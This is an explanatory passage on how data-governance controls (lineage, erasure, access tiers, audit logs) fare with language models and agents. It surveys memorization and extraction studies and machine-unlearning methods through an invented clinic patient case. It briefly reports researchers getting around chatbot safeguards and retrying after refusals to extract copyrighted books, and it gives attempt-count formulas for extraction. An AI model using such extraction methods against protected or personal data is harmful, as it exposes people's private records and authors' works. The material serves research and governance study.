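# Where controls designed for static data break down when applied to systems that act

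## What data controls assume, and what a model or an agent changes

Data governance is the set of rules, roles and processes that an organisation or society uses to control how data is kept and used. A hospital is doing data governance when it decides who may open a patient's file, how long the file stays on its servers and who answers for a mistake in it. The field developed around databases. Organisations now also apply its tools to AI models trained on their data and to agents, which are models run in a loop with access to other software, so that they can send an email or change a database. Whether the tools still work there depends on the assumptions they were built on.

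A standard definition of data governance comes from DAMA International, an association of data professionals whose *Data Management Body of Knowledge* is a common handbook in the field. DAMA-RMC's *DMBoK Figure 14 Context Diagram* (2023) reproduces it as "the exercise of authority and control" over "the management of data assets" through planning, monitoring and enforcement. Governance in this sense is oversight of the data managers who collect, store and maintain the data. It includes settling who may make decisions about the data, writing the policies on access and security, and checking that people follow them.

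*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra, 2026) points out that "assets" in that definition covers things that exist, can be inventoried, and have an owner, a location and a lifecycle from creation to disposal. A data asset is a body of data that an organisation treats this way. This framing has been useful because it gave the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, something definite to attach duties to, such as keeping records of processing. According to the same book, DAMA's 2017 edition does not cover AI. A third edition has been under way since June 2025, and DAMA International's *DAMA-DMBOK® 3.0 Project* lists AI among the topics it will add.

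### Four controls, as a database uses them

Lineage is the record of where data came from, what people or programs did to it and what they made from it. Darapaneni and colleagues give an example using a public table of heart-disease patients. Their program loads the table, checks it, fills each gap with the most common value in that column, and checks it again. It records the inputs and outputs of every step. A script then uses those records to draw a graph showing that the clean table came from the raw one through the gap-filling step. A researcher who later uses the clean table can find out that six of its values were filled in rather than measured.

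Deletion is the removal of data, sometimes because a person has a legal right to demand it. The GDPR gives six grounds for such a demand and five exceptions. *Implementation of the right to erasure by controllers* (2026), a report from the EDPB, the board of Europe's data protection authorities, describes an ordinary case. Someone in Malta asked a vehicle insurer for a quote but never bought a policy. The insurer kept the person's data although no law required it to, and the Maltese authority ordered it to erase the data.

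Access tiers are levels of permission that determine who may read a dataset or use a model, and how. All of Us, a large American health-research programme, has three. Under its *Data Access Framework*, anyone can use the public tier without a login, the registered tier requires a login, and the controlled tier requires a further approval. The public tier contains only summary statistics, while the registered tier contains data on individuals, including some from their electronic health records.

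An audit log records who did what to which resource and when, so that someone can check later. Suppose a patient suspects that a neighbour who works at the hospital has been reading the patient's file. Each time anyone opened the file, the records system logged the user's name, the time, and whether the user changed anything. The hospital's privacy officer searches for the patient's number and reads through the list of names.

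### Five assumptions

These controls work on a database because five things are true, or nearly true, of it. The list is this reference's own, based on how the controls operate, and is not a published standard.

1. The custodian can identify the governed item. An erasure request needs a key, such as a patient number, that picks out the rows about one person. A lineage graph needs a name for every table, and a log entry needs something to point at.
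2. The custodian can locate the item's copies. Deleting a row achieves little if the marketing department has its own copy of it.
3. The custodian can remove the item without changing the rest. When a database administrator deletes one patient's row, the next patient's row stays as it was. Otherwise each erasure request would also be a decision about everybody else's data.
4. The item does nothing by itself. An audit log has one column for the user and another for the resource, and a patient's file only ever appears in the second.
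5. Controlling who reads the item controls what happens to it. An access tier does its work at the moment of reading and then stops. It leaves the rest to the reader, which is tolerable when the reader is a researcher whom an institution has trained and can discipline.

Some of these assumptions do not fully hold even for ordinary databases. The EDPB's report drew on investigations by 32 authorities, to which 764 organisations responded. Half of the authorities raised concerns about deleting personal data from back-ups. Many organisations had no procedure for it. Some waited until a newer back-up overwrote the old one, and some said they could not alter part of a back-up that they had to preserve whole. Others offered to anonymise the data instead of deleting it, but only partly masked it.

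So the second and third assumptions were always somewhat idealised. Still, the patient's record in a forgotten back-up has the patient's name on it, and someone with enough time and money can find it and overwrite it, as a few of the organisations did with strings of random characters. Deleting data from a trained model is a different problem. In *Forget Me Not?*, a law-review article on deletion from AI models, Hutson, Whitney and Conrad observe that a regulator's usual tools "presume data sits in tidy rows". They argue that legislators wrote privacy law for discrete databases, whereas a generative model generalises from its data and does not simply store it.

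### What training does to a record

A language model is a very large network of simple processing units. Each connection between units has a weight, a number that sets its strength. As the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains, developers train the network by giving it examples and adjusting the weights whenever it makes a mistake, so that it does a little better next time. A large model goes through billions or trillions of examples in its first and longest stage, called pre-training. Developers then refine it in shorter stages, including fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, chosen dataset such as radiological images.

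Each training example changes many weights, and the changes from different examples accumulate in the same weights. Each change also depends on the earlier ones, so no group of weights corresponds to one patient the way a row does. Once training ends, the developer can delete every training file and the model will run as before. Researchers who study memorization have run experiments on whether someone can still recover the text of a particular record from the weights.

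A model's weights stay fixed during ordinary use, but its context changes from task to task. The context is the text and data the model receives, such as instructions, a user's question and sometimes documents. Many systems find those documents with a search index. The index holds short passages, each with an embedding, which is a list of numbers that roughly represents what the passage is about. When a question arrives, software finds passages whose embeddings are similar to the question's and copies them into the context. The model can then answer from a record it was never trained on.

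### How text becomes an action

There is no agreed definition of an agent, according to the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) from IMDA, Singapore's media and technology regulator. But the definitions in use overlap considerably. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes an agent as an AI that makes plans towards goals, carries out tasks with several uncertain steps, and interacts with its environment "with little to no human oversight". Its examples include creating files and delegating work to other agents.

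The model inside an agent still only produces text, but some of that text consists of tool calls. A tool call is a request in an agreed format that names a tool and specifies what to do with it, such as looking up a particular patient, paying an invoice or sending a message to a given address. Ordinary software around the model reads the request, runs it with whatever permissions the agent has, and adds the result to the context. The model then uses that result to produce its next piece of text, and the cycle repeats until the task ends or someone stops it. An agent can therefore send a letter to Dr Hall by writing a tool call, whereas a chatbot can only suggest sending it.

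Most agents also have a memory. The software saves information from one session, often as plain notes, and supplies it again in later ones. This agent memory is separate from the weights and from the context, which otherwise disappears when the session closes.

How much an agent can change depends on its design. IMDA separates an agent's action-space (what its tools and permissions allow it to do) from its autonomy (how far it chooses its own steps). Read access to a customer database lets an agent look up entries, while write access lets it alter them. A person may approve every action, approve only critical ones such as deleting a database, or only watch. Some agents control a whole computer and browser and can click or type wherever a human user could, so their possible actions are hard to list in advance.

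An action usually leaves new data behind. A payment changes a ledger, and the agent may read that ledger the next day. Darapaneni and colleagues write the cycle as

D(t) → AI(t) → A(t) → D(t+1)

where D(t) is the data available at a given time, AI(t) is the system's processing of it, and A(t) is the action that follows. They offer this as a conceptual statement and not as a model to estimate. Its point is that rules about D(t) alone leave most of the cycle without any rules, and that includes the part that produces the next round of data.

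### The argument that the classical model no longer fits

Darapaneni and colleagues argue that every classical control assumes an object that "holds still long enough to be governed", and that generative and agentic systems violate this assumption in four ways at once.

Models and agents produce information that nobody collected. A model may infer from a list of prescriptions that a patient is pregnant, although the patient told no one and no form has a field for it. This inference can be personal data, but no data inventory lists it because nobody decided to create it.

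Models also produce their output probabilistically. The same question can get different answers at different times, and source records influence an answer rather than being copied into it. This undermines lineage tracking, which assumes a definite path from input to output. It also undermines deletion, because a record's influence has no specific location from which it can be deleted.

Conversations, user profiles, plans and the results of past tool calls also persist as state and shape what the system does later. According to the book, most organisations have no retention rule for this information.

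The last of the four, which the book calls decisive, is that an output can become an action, such as a payment, a message, a database entry or the refusal of a service. The fourth and fifth assumptions then both fail, because the system being governed now appears in the "user" column of the audit log, and knowing that it has permission to read a file no longer helps much in predicting what will happen after it does.

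None of this is new on its own. Lenders used statistical credit scores, which are both inferred and probabilistic, long before language models existed, and websites have kept user profiles for almost as long as they have existed. Software could already act, too. The book recounts how Knight Capital, a trading firm, updated seven of its eight order-routing servers in August 2012 and left a dormant function on the eighth. In about 45 minutes, the system made unintended trades of more than 397 million shares, and the firm lost over $460 million.

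Agents do seem to change who decides the sequence of steps. Engineers had written Knight's faulty function, and anyone who read the code could have worked out what it would do. According to the book, the classical assumption held while people and programs handled data through workflows that someone had designed. An agent assembles its workflow as it runs, using whatever is in its context, which may include a web page or an email written by a stranger. This is a better argument than the bare claim that AI systems "act", and it makes the fourth point the strongest of the four.

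The point about state looks weaker, because agent memory is stored text and an organisation without a retention rule for it could write one, though finding every copy may be harder. Some of the old controls also work on models. A model's weights are a file with a name, an owner and a place on a disk, and an administrator can lock or delete it like any other. Problems arise when an organisation needs to govern one person's data inside that file, or the behaviour of the system that runs it. Specialists disagree about whether "data asset" is still a useful description of such a system.

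### One patient's record

A single invented case makes it possible to try each control on the same material. A clinic keeps a record of one patient in its database, with a name, a date of birth, a diagnosis of epilepsy and a current prescription. Over a year, the clinic and its software use the record in four more ways:

- The clinic fine-tunes a language model on several years of patient records, so that the model can draft letters in the clinic's usual style. This patient's record is one training example among many thousands.
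- The clinic loads its records into a search index for staff. The index now holds passages from the patient's record, each with its embedding.
- A receptionist asks an agent to rearrange the patient's appointment. While doing so the agent saves a note to its memory: the patient has epilepsy and prefers calls in the morning.
- Some weeks later the agent arranges a referral. It emails a neurologist at another hospital and quotes two sentences from the record.

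The neurologist's office answers the email. The agent reads the answer and files it in the clinic's database as a new entry under the same patient's name.

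## Storage: whether a model contains its training data

Once the clinic has fine-tuned its letter-writing model, it needs to know whether the model contains the patient's record. Neither yes nor no is correct for models in general. Developers have tended to say no. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI told the US Copyright Office in 2023 that its models "do not store copies" of what they learn from. Authors who are suing AI companies say yes, arguing that a model is a giant copying machine, and courts have begun to rule on the point. Most of the evidence comes from experiments on published books, because researchers can check a model's output against the printed text.

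### Memorization, extraction and what resembles them

Memorization is the encoding of specific training text in a model's weights, so that the weights can reproduce it. Extraction is getting the model to output that text. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (Cooper, 2026) calls memorization a fact about the model and extraction a fact about its outputs. Any text that can be extracted must have been memorized. Researchers cannot read text directly off the weights, so they mostly measure memorization through extraction. Their figures are usually minimums, because a model may have memorized text that nobody manages to extract.

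A model can produce a correct output without having memorized it. For example, a model that has learned arithmetic can add two numbers it has never seen together. This is called generalization, where the model learns a pattern that many examples share and applies it to a new case.

A model can infer facts that were never in its training data, such as a pregnancy from a list of prescriptions. The inference may be right, but the model holds no copy of it, and deleting a training record would not prevent the model from making it.

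Most training text probably leaves only diffuse influence, meaning that it shifted the weights and slightly affects the model's behaviour, but nobody can recover the text. The patient's record might have made the clinic's model a little more likely to begin a referral with the diagnosis. Thousands of other records had the same effect, and the resulting tendency contains nothing about this patient.

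### The probability that a passage comes out

A language model handles text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and software picks one. In the standard test, discoverable extraction, researchers take 100 tokens of training text, give the model the first 50 (about 37 words), and check whether it produces the other 50 exactly.

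Researchers used to run this test only once, with software that always picked the most likely next token. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues, 2024) showed that this misses memorized text. In one example, the model matched the training text for 36 tokens and then went wrong because the correct next token ranked second. When the software chose at random among the 40 most likely tokens, weighted by probability, the model had a 16.2% chance of producing the whole passage.

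They therefore measure q, the probability that one attempt produces the passage. It is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

q = q₁ × q₂ × … × q₅₀

A model that gives every correct token a 90% probability has only about a 0.5% probability (q) of producing all 50 tokens correctly, since 0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 0.005. Even a q of 0.1% requires a geometric mean of about 87% per token, which is very high for ordinary prose.

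One attempt fails with probability 1 − q, and n independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − q)ⁿ. The chance of seeing the passage at least once is therefore

P = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

and the number of attempts needed for a given P is

n ≥ log(1 − P) / log(1 − q).

For q = 0.001 and P = 0.9, this is log 0.1 / log 0.999 ≈ 2,301.4, so a 90% chance takes 2,302 attempts. After 1,000 attempts the chance is about 63%. Few people would ask a chatbot the same thing 2,302 times, but an attacker might. Hayes and colleagues point out that an attacker can often recognise the right phone or credit card number by checking it by other means. They decline to name an acceptable n and P, because a stock phrase and a person's private details need different limits.

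### Ruling out ordinary prediction

A model can complete some passages without having memorized them, because they are easy to predict. To account for this, *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) tested OLMo 2 32B, a model with 32 billion weights and a public training set, on 5,000 Wikipedia passages from that set and 5,000 from articles dated after it closed. When the test required only 10 further tokens, the model completed 7.54% of the training passages and 1.84% of the later ones, so about a quarter of the apparent memorization was ordinary prediction. With 50 tokens, the rates fell to 0.74% and 0.04%, and the single passage behind the 0.04% turned out to be training text.

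Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, are more sceptical, arguing that an output proves little by itself because people can coax a model into almost any output. In their experiments on carefully de-duplicated text, once the training set was large enough, models completed training passages no more often than unseen ones. They attributed all the remaining "extraction" to generalization. Cooper and colleagues reply that extraction is good evidence when training text is clearly more extractable than comparable unseen text. The two positions seem closer than they sound, because Morris and colleagues made the same kind of comparison. They found no gap in their setting, but the gap is very large for some books.

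The comparison also identifies memorized text that nobody could realistically extract. Cooper and colleagues tested Meta's Llama 3.1 70B on *The Da Vinci Code*, using a newer book by the same author as the baseline. By that standard, the model has memorized 68.5% of the older book, but only 12.3% of that book is likely to come out word for word within 100,000 attempts. Some of the rest has a q of around 10⁻²¹, which still counts as evidence of memorization because nothing in the newer book scored higher. By the formula above, a 95% chance of seeing such a passage would take about 3 × 10²¹ attempts, which at a thousand attempts per second is nearly seven times the age of the universe.

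### Books in models that anyone can download

Lawsuits are about particular works, and an average over a training set is little help in judging any one of them. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) examined books one at a time, using models whose weights anyone can download. The study first appeared in May 2025 and has since grown to 200 books and 14 models. The books came from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 titles that Meta, among others, used for training. The researchers drew half of their sample at random and chose the other half to include popular books, obscure ones, and books by authors who were suing Meta. They moved a 100-token window along each book in steps of ten characters, calculated q for the second half of each window, and counted a passage as extractable if q was at least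 0.1%.

Most of the models had memorized little or nothing of most of the books. Only about 0.6% of randomly chosen Books3 passages were extractable even from Llama 3.1 70B. But that model had memorized almost all of *1984* and the first Harry Potter novel. Passages with a q of at least 1% covered 91% of the Harry Potter book, and passages with a q of at least 50% covered 43%. Given the book's first few words, the model generated a near-exact copy of all 304 pages, which scored 0.992 on a similarity scale where 1 is a perfect match. For *Sandman Slim*, a novel by one of the writers suing Meta, coverage stayed below 0.4% in the models the researchers compared in detail.

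Model size alone did not determine how much text could be extracted either. Extractable passages covered about 49% of *The Alchemist* in Llama 3.1 70B, but only 3.9% and 5.8% in two models of similar size from DeepSeek and Alibaba. Larger models generally memorize more, as do models trained on the same text many times, but the researchers say that nobody fully understands why models memorize some text and not the rest.

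The researchers checked the method on Phi 4, which Microsoft did not train on whole copyrighted books. Phi 4 reproduced only a few famous quotations from one book that they tested at length, including lines from the King James Bible and a speech by Barack Obama. It had very probably learned these from other sources. So a model can still reproduce parts of a book that its developer kept out of the training data.

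The sample is about 0.1% of Books3, and the authors warn against generalizing from it. Their figures also depend on how much text the model receives first. When they supplied 800 tokens of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* instead of 50, the extractable share rose from about 12.5% to nearly 80%.

### Commercial models and their safeguards

The open-weight models in that study continue whatever text they receive. Companies train commercial chatbots further, and often add filters, to stop them from reproducing copyrighted work. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested four of these chatbots in August and September 2025. They tried to extract thirteen books, eleven of them under copyright in the United States, and counted only near-exact passages of at least 100 words.

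Claude 3.7 Sonnet output four whole books nearly verbatim, with more than 94% of each text matching. *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* and *1984* are in copyright, while *Frankenstein* and *The Great Gatsby* are not. The results for the Harry Potter book were:

| Model | Share of the book in the output | Longest near-exact passage | Cost of the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 words | $119.97 |
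| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 words | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 words | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 words | $1.37 |

The researchers had to get around safeguards before Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 would start reproducing a book, whereas Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied directly. They used different settings for each model and mostly reported the best run, so they warn against using the results to rank the models. Most of their other runs recovered 10% of a book or less. As a check, they tried a novel published in July 2025, after all four models' training data ended, and no model could continue even its opening.

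A refusal reveals little about what a model stores. GPT-4.1 refused to continue at the end of the first chapter, which left the figure at 4%. When the researchers tried each chapter separately and retried after refusals, they recovered more of the text.

Liu and colleagues found something similar in Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released both before and after its training as an assistant. The earlier version reproduced a good deal of book text and the assistant version very little, but fine-tuning the assistant on novels by Haruki Murakami restored much of what the earlier version could reproduce. The researchers also fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1. GPT-4o had never reproduced more than 26 words in a row before fine-tuning, but afterwards the longest run from the three models exceeded 460 words.

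Liu and colleagues' headline figure, that the models reproduced up to 85–90% of some books, is much weaker. Cooper, a co-author of most of the extraction studies described here, objects that it includes matches as short as five words and that the prompts may have leaked some of the wording. Liu and colleagues' own breakdown supports the first objection: in tests on authors outside the fine-tuning data, about 77% of the matched words were in runs of five to nine words, and under 6% were in runs of 50 or more. Cooper also says that the paper lacks negative controls. It does report two, but they compare the books with unrelated material, which tests for chance matches rather than leaks. Cooper accepts the long runs as real extraction, and for one book, *Coraline*, runs of at least 50 words covered 69% of the text. These runs are enough to show that a model can refuse to recite a book that is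 still in its weights.

All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the percentages may not apply to the models that companies sell in late 2026.

### Near-copies

A test for exact matches misses a copy with one misplaced space. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (March 2026), in *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, counted outputs as matches if they differed from the training text by up to five token edits. They added up the probabilities of the near-copies their search found. Because the search can miss some, the sum is a lower bound on the probability that the model produces a near-copy.

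The share of passages from 10,000 Wikipedia articles that could be extracted from OLMo 2 32B rose from 1.42% to 2.57% under the looser standard. The rate was 0.61% under the older test, which allowed one attempt and required an exact match. Rates stayed near zero for articles from after the training cutoff, so chance matches alone do not explain the increase.

The gap widened with model size. In *The Great Gatsby*, the number of passages that only the looser test caught rose from 76 in the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 to 1,606 in the 70-billion version. For about 80% of those 1,606, the model could not have produced the exact text under the sampling rule the researchers used. An organisation that searches a model's outputs for exact strings from a patient's record could therefore miss a copy that a reader would recognise.

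### How much a model has room for

Morris and colleagues measured how much a model can memorize in total. They trained small models on strings of random tokens, which contain no patterns, so a model can predict them only by memorizing them.

The unit is the bit, the information in one yes-or-no answer. Picking one token out of 2,048 takes 11 bits, so a random string of 64 such tokens takes 704. After training, the researchers worked out how many bits someone would still need to specify the string with the model's help. The saving is what the model has memorized:

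memorized bits = H(x) − H(x | model)

Here H(x) is the length of the shortest description of the string x, and H(x | model) is the shortest description for someone who has the model. They estimate the second term from the probability that the model gives the string: the higher the probability, the fewer bits remain. For ordinary text they also bring in a reference model that knows the language in general:

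unintended memorization = H(x | reference) − H(x | reference, model)

Grammar and common knowledge then drop out, because the reference model already supplies them. What remains is information about the particular passage.

As the researchers added random data, the amount a model memorized rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. At that rate, a model with 8 billion parameters can memorize 28.8 billion bits, or 3.6 gigabytes. Morris and colleagues give the example of a model of this size trained on 15 trillion tokens, which they put at about 7 terabytes. It could memorize about one bit for every 520 tokens, or roughly one yes-or-no answer per page of text.

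The 3.6 figure is one of several estimates. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) gives a range of 2 to 4 bits from earlier work, and *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports about 0.78 from a random-data test with a different set-up. Morris and colleagues measured capacity only on models of up to 20 million parameters, so applying their figure to 8 billion is a large extrapolation. But the conclusion that the model cannot be storing most of its training set word for word does not depend on this figure. The 8-billion-parameter file takes up about 32 gigabytes, less than half a percent of the size of the training text, and no known method compresses ordinary text that far without losing most of it.

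This limit applies to the total amount a model can store, so it does not rule out storing any particular text. A novel takes up about half a megabyte, so 3.6 gigabytes has room for about 7,000 novels even without compression.

It protects the clinic's patient even less. Suppose the clinic fine-tunes the same model on 20,000 records of 500 tokens each, or 10 million tokens in total. The model's capacity is nearly 2,900 bits per token, far more than it would need to memorize them all. Morris and colleagues found that models with enough capacity memorized small datasets completely. Their models made many more passes over the data than a clinic's would, and pre-training will already have used much of the capacity, so this does not prove that the clinic's model holds the patient's record. But the clinic cannot argue that its dataset was too big to memorize.

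### Why nobody can draw up a list

A model stores copies of some items in its training data, but most items have only a diffuse influence on it, and nobody can list which items it has copied. The tests described here start from a text that someone already has and check whether the model can reproduce it. Clear reproduction is good evidence of a copy, but a failure may mean only that the researchers gave the model too little text to start from, or that its safeguards blocked the output.

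Testing everything would also take a lot of computing. The study of 200 books took the equivalent of 394 days on a single graphics processor. Membership inference, a method for judging from a model's predictions whether a text was in its training data, takes less computing. Morris and colleagues found that it succeeds more often than extraction, but their formula predicts that it does no better than guessing on an average passage from a modern model's training data.

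The clinic could still test this one patient's record by measuring the probability the model assigns to its text and comparing that with the results for similar records the clinic had kept out of training. A much higher probability would show that the model had memorized the record, but an ordinary one would not settle whether it had.

This breaks the first two of the five assumptions. The custodian cannot identify the governed item, because the patient number that identifies a row in the database does not correspond to anything in the weights. The custodian also cannot locate the item's copies. The clinic knows which disk holds the model file, but it cannot tell whether the file contains the record, where in the weights the record would be, or how many near-copies the model could produce.

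## Removal: deleting training data from a trained model

Suppose the epilepsy patient asks the clinic to delete the record. An administrator can delete the row from the database and the matching example from the fine-tuning files, but this doesn't change the letter-writing model. Researchers in machine unlearning try to change a trained model so that it resembles one trained without certain examples. They call those examples the forget set and the rest of the training data the retain set.

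### What would count as removal

The usual definition compares the changed model with one that never saw the forget set. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, a paper about how researchers use the word "unlearning", state it formally. If D is the training data, F the forget set and D∖F everything else, unlearning is exact when

distribution of Unlearn(Train(D), F) = distribution of Train(D∖F).

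The equation compares distributions because training involves chance. Software shuffles the examples and often starts from random weights, so two runs on the same data give different models. The most the clinic can require is that the unlearning procedure produces each possible model as often as retraining without the patient's record would.

Exact equality is hard to reach, so most researchers allow a tolerance τ:

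Dist(unlearned, retrained) ≤ τ

Here Dist is some measure of the distance between the two distributions. One common version requires that, for every set S of possible models,

Pr[unlearned model in S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[retrained model in S] + δ,

and the same with the two models swapped. Let S be the models that complete the patient's record with the word "epilepsy". If 2% of retrained models would do so, then with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0 at most about 2.2% of unlearned models may.

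The definition makes deletion hard to check. Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues point out in *Machine Unlearning* (2019) that training on the same data may produce models with different weights, and that two models may have the same weights even though they were trained on different data. An inspector therefore cannot tell from a finished model whether the clinic removed the record, and has to look for evidence in the procedure the clinic followed.

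Differential privacy, a way of training that limits how much any one example can affect the model, does not meet the definition either. Bourtoule and colleagues note that the limit is always above zero, because a model that no example could affect would learn nothing. Training this way also does not carry out a later request to delete a record.

The definition also requires an exact list of the examples to delete, called the forget set. The clinic can find the patient's own record by its number, but a sister's record may mention the patient's epilepsy under family history. In their survey *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) warn that a forget set chosen for convenience can leave out records that contributed to what the model learned.

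### Retraining

The most direct method is to delete the forget set from the training data, discard the model and train a new one. Researchers often call this the gold standard. Retraining a large language model can cost more than any single deletion request justifies. In *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024), Bogen, Cooper and colleagues suggest that a developer could collect requests and retrain periodically, although it might still have to retrain many times.

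The clinic can remove a patient's record from its model more easily than the developer of a large model can remove a page of pre-training data. The clinic fine-tuned a base model that another organisation had pre-trained, presumably without the record. It can return to that base model and repeat the fine-tuning with the other records. This removes the record in the full sense of the definition and takes one fine-tuning run. The developer has no comparable model to return to, because the page may have influenced the weights from early in pre-training.

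Even so, the third of the five assumptions, that a custodian can remove an item without changing the rest, does not hold. The new training run changes weights throughout the model, so the model may write different letters about other patients, and the clinic would have to test it again.

### Sharded training

Bourtoule and colleagues designed a training method that makes later deletions cheaper. They call it SISA, for sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated. It works as follows:

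1. The developer splits the training data at random into shards, with each example in only one of them.
2. A separate model trains on each shard, and the models exchange nothing during training.
3. Within a shard, the data arrives in slices. The software saves the model's weights before adding each new slice.
4. In use, every model answers the question and the system takes a majority vote.
5. To delete an example, the developer finds its shard and slice, loads the weights saved before that slice, and trains that one model again from there without the example.

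The other models never saw the example, so the result is as good as retraining the same system in full. With 20 shards, deleting one example means retraining on about 5% of the data. Slicing reduces that work by roughly another third on average, because a deleted example is as likely to be in a late slice as an early one.

The tests used 20 shards with 50 slices each. On a dataset of shopping records, SISA handled 8 deletions 4.63 times as fast as full retraining. On photographs of house numbers, it handled 18 deletions 2.45 times as fast. Accuracy fell by less than two percentage points in both cases. On ImageNet, a much harder collection of pictures in 1,000 categories, SISA handled 39 deletions only 1.36 times as fast, and accuracy fell by 19.45 points because each model trained on too few pictures per category. Starting every model from one already trained on other images reduced the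 drop to about two points.

The gain shrinks quickly when requests arrive together. A given shard escapes one random deletion with probability 0.95, and escapes a batch of k deletions with probability 0.95^k. The expected share of shards to retrain is therefore

1 − 0.95^k.

This gives about 23% for 5 requests, 64% for 20 and 92% for 50. A developer who handles 50 requests in one batch therefore does about 92% of the work of ordinary retraining and ends up with a worse model.

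Handling the same 50 requests one at a time means retraining one shard for each, which takes as much compute as 2.5 full training runs. Retraining the whole model after each request would take 50 full runs. Batching the requests uses even less compute (0.92 of a run), but it removes most of the benefit of sharding. Sharding helps an organisation that gets few requests or has to act on each one promptly.

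According to *Adaptive Machine Unlearning* (2021), SISA's exact guarantee is also limited to deletion requests that do not depend on the models the developer has published. A request does depend on them if, for example, a patient asks for deletion because a published model recited their record. The developer can extend a guarantee to such requests, according to the paper, by choosing the shards independently of one another.

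Few developers of language models could use the method. Lizzo and Heck (2026), in *Unlearning in LLMs*, judge it rarely practical for these models because it needs a special training process and much more storage. Bogen and colleagues add that nobody can apply it to an existing model, such as Llama 3. A developer would have to commit to the special training and extra storage before receiving the first deletion request.

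### Replaying a recorded run

*Unlearning at Scale* (Abdullah X, 2025) describes a way to delete examples from a training run by replaying part of the run without them. The method relies on a computer getting exactly the same result whenever it repeats exactly the same calculation. During training, the system logs the examples in each small batch, the random seed and the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the weights. It also saves the weights at intervals. To delete an example, the system loads the last weights saved before that example first appeared and replays the log from there, replacing the example with a blank sequence that contributes nothing to the updates.

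Abdullah X tried this on further training of Pythia 2.8B, an open model, and deleted a random 5% of the examples. A separate run of the same calculation gave an identical model, with all 2,775,208,960 numbers matching bit for bit. Yoon and colleagues describe exact unlearning as rarely attainable at large scale, so this is an advance. However, the two runs shared most of their code, and each used a single graphics processor for under an hour.

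The replay saved almost no time. It took 3,136 seconds, against 3,183 for the original training. When deleted examples are scattered at random, one of them nearly always appears close to the start. For m deleted examples in a single pass through the data, the expected share of the run to replay is about

m / (m + 1),

which is half the run for one example and 95% for twenty. The method is cheap only when the deleted examples all came late.

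More than one model can fit the description "the model trained without this record". Abdullah X's system leaves a gap where each deleted example used to be. Closing the gaps and regrouping the remaining examples produced different weights, although the retained data were the same. Either model could be a reasonable target, so an organisation that promises exact deletion should state which one it means.

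The log still lists the identifiers of the deleted examples. If the clinic had used patient numbers as identifiers, it would be keeping a list of the patients who had asked it to delete their data.

### Making the text less likely

Most work on language models takes the easier approach of trying to stop the finished model from producing certain content. Bogen and colleagues call this output suppression. It does not imply that the content has been removed from the weights.

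Gradient ascent is the simplest version. In ordinary training, software measures the model's loss, which is high when the model gives the correct text a low probability, and adjusts the weights to reduce it. Gradient ascent adjusts them the other way on the forget set:

θ_new = θ + η∇L(θ; F),

where θ stands for the weights, L for the loss and η for the size of the step. The loss has no upper limit, so the process has no natural stopping point and soon damages the rest of the model. Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction*, applied it to news articles without any counterweight. The model's score fell to zero on the articles it was supposed to forget and also on those it was supposed to keep. Developers therefore usually add a second term that keeps the loss low on the retain set.

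Negative preference optimization (NPO) treats the forgotten text as a bad answer and makes the model prefer it less. Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, write its loss for a passage x as

−(2/β) × log σ(−β log(π(x) / π₀(x))).

Here π(x) is the probability that the changing model gives the passage, π₀(x) is the probability under the original model, β is a setting, and σ is a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Differentiating shows that each step equals a gradient-ascent step multiplied by

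2π^β / (π^β + π₀^β).

The multiplier starts at 1, when the two probabilities are equal. With β = 1, it falls to about 0.18 once the passage has become ten times less likely. Lizzo and Heck report that this decline considerably slows the collapse seen with gradient ascent.

Other methods act on the model's internal representations, the lists of numbers that each layer computes from the text and passes to the next. A well-known one, representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), picks a random direction u and trains the model to reduce

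‖h − c·u‖²

for every token of the forget set, where h is the token's representation at a chosen layer and c is a fixed scale. Later layers then receive something close to noise whenever the topic comes up, and the answer is useless. Developers can also train a model to reply that it does not know, or to give a false answer in place of the true one.

An output filter checks a model's answers before the user sees them, without changing the model itself. Bogen and colleagues observe that a filter against pictures of Spiderman has to recognise Spiderman, so the system as a whole keeps the information even if the model has lost it. The problem is more serious for the clinic, whose filter would need to hold the patient's name and diagnosis in order to block them. The filter could store them in a scrambled form that only allows exact comparison, but it would then miss near-copies.

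### Five mismatches between aims and methods

Bogen and colleagues argue that people ask unlearning to do things it cannot do, however good the algorithms become. They list five mismatches:

1. Suppressing an output does not replace removing the training data. The assistant version of Llama 3.1 405B recited very little of the books it had memorized until researchers fine-tuned it. If a law required the developer to take a book out of the training data, the assistant's reticence would not satisfy it.
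2. Removing training data does not guarantee that a similar output never appears. A model that has learned what phone numbers look like may still generate a deleted one. Bogen and colleagues also describe CommonCanvas, an image model whose training data included Mickey Mouse only in people's personal photographs. It can still draw the character.
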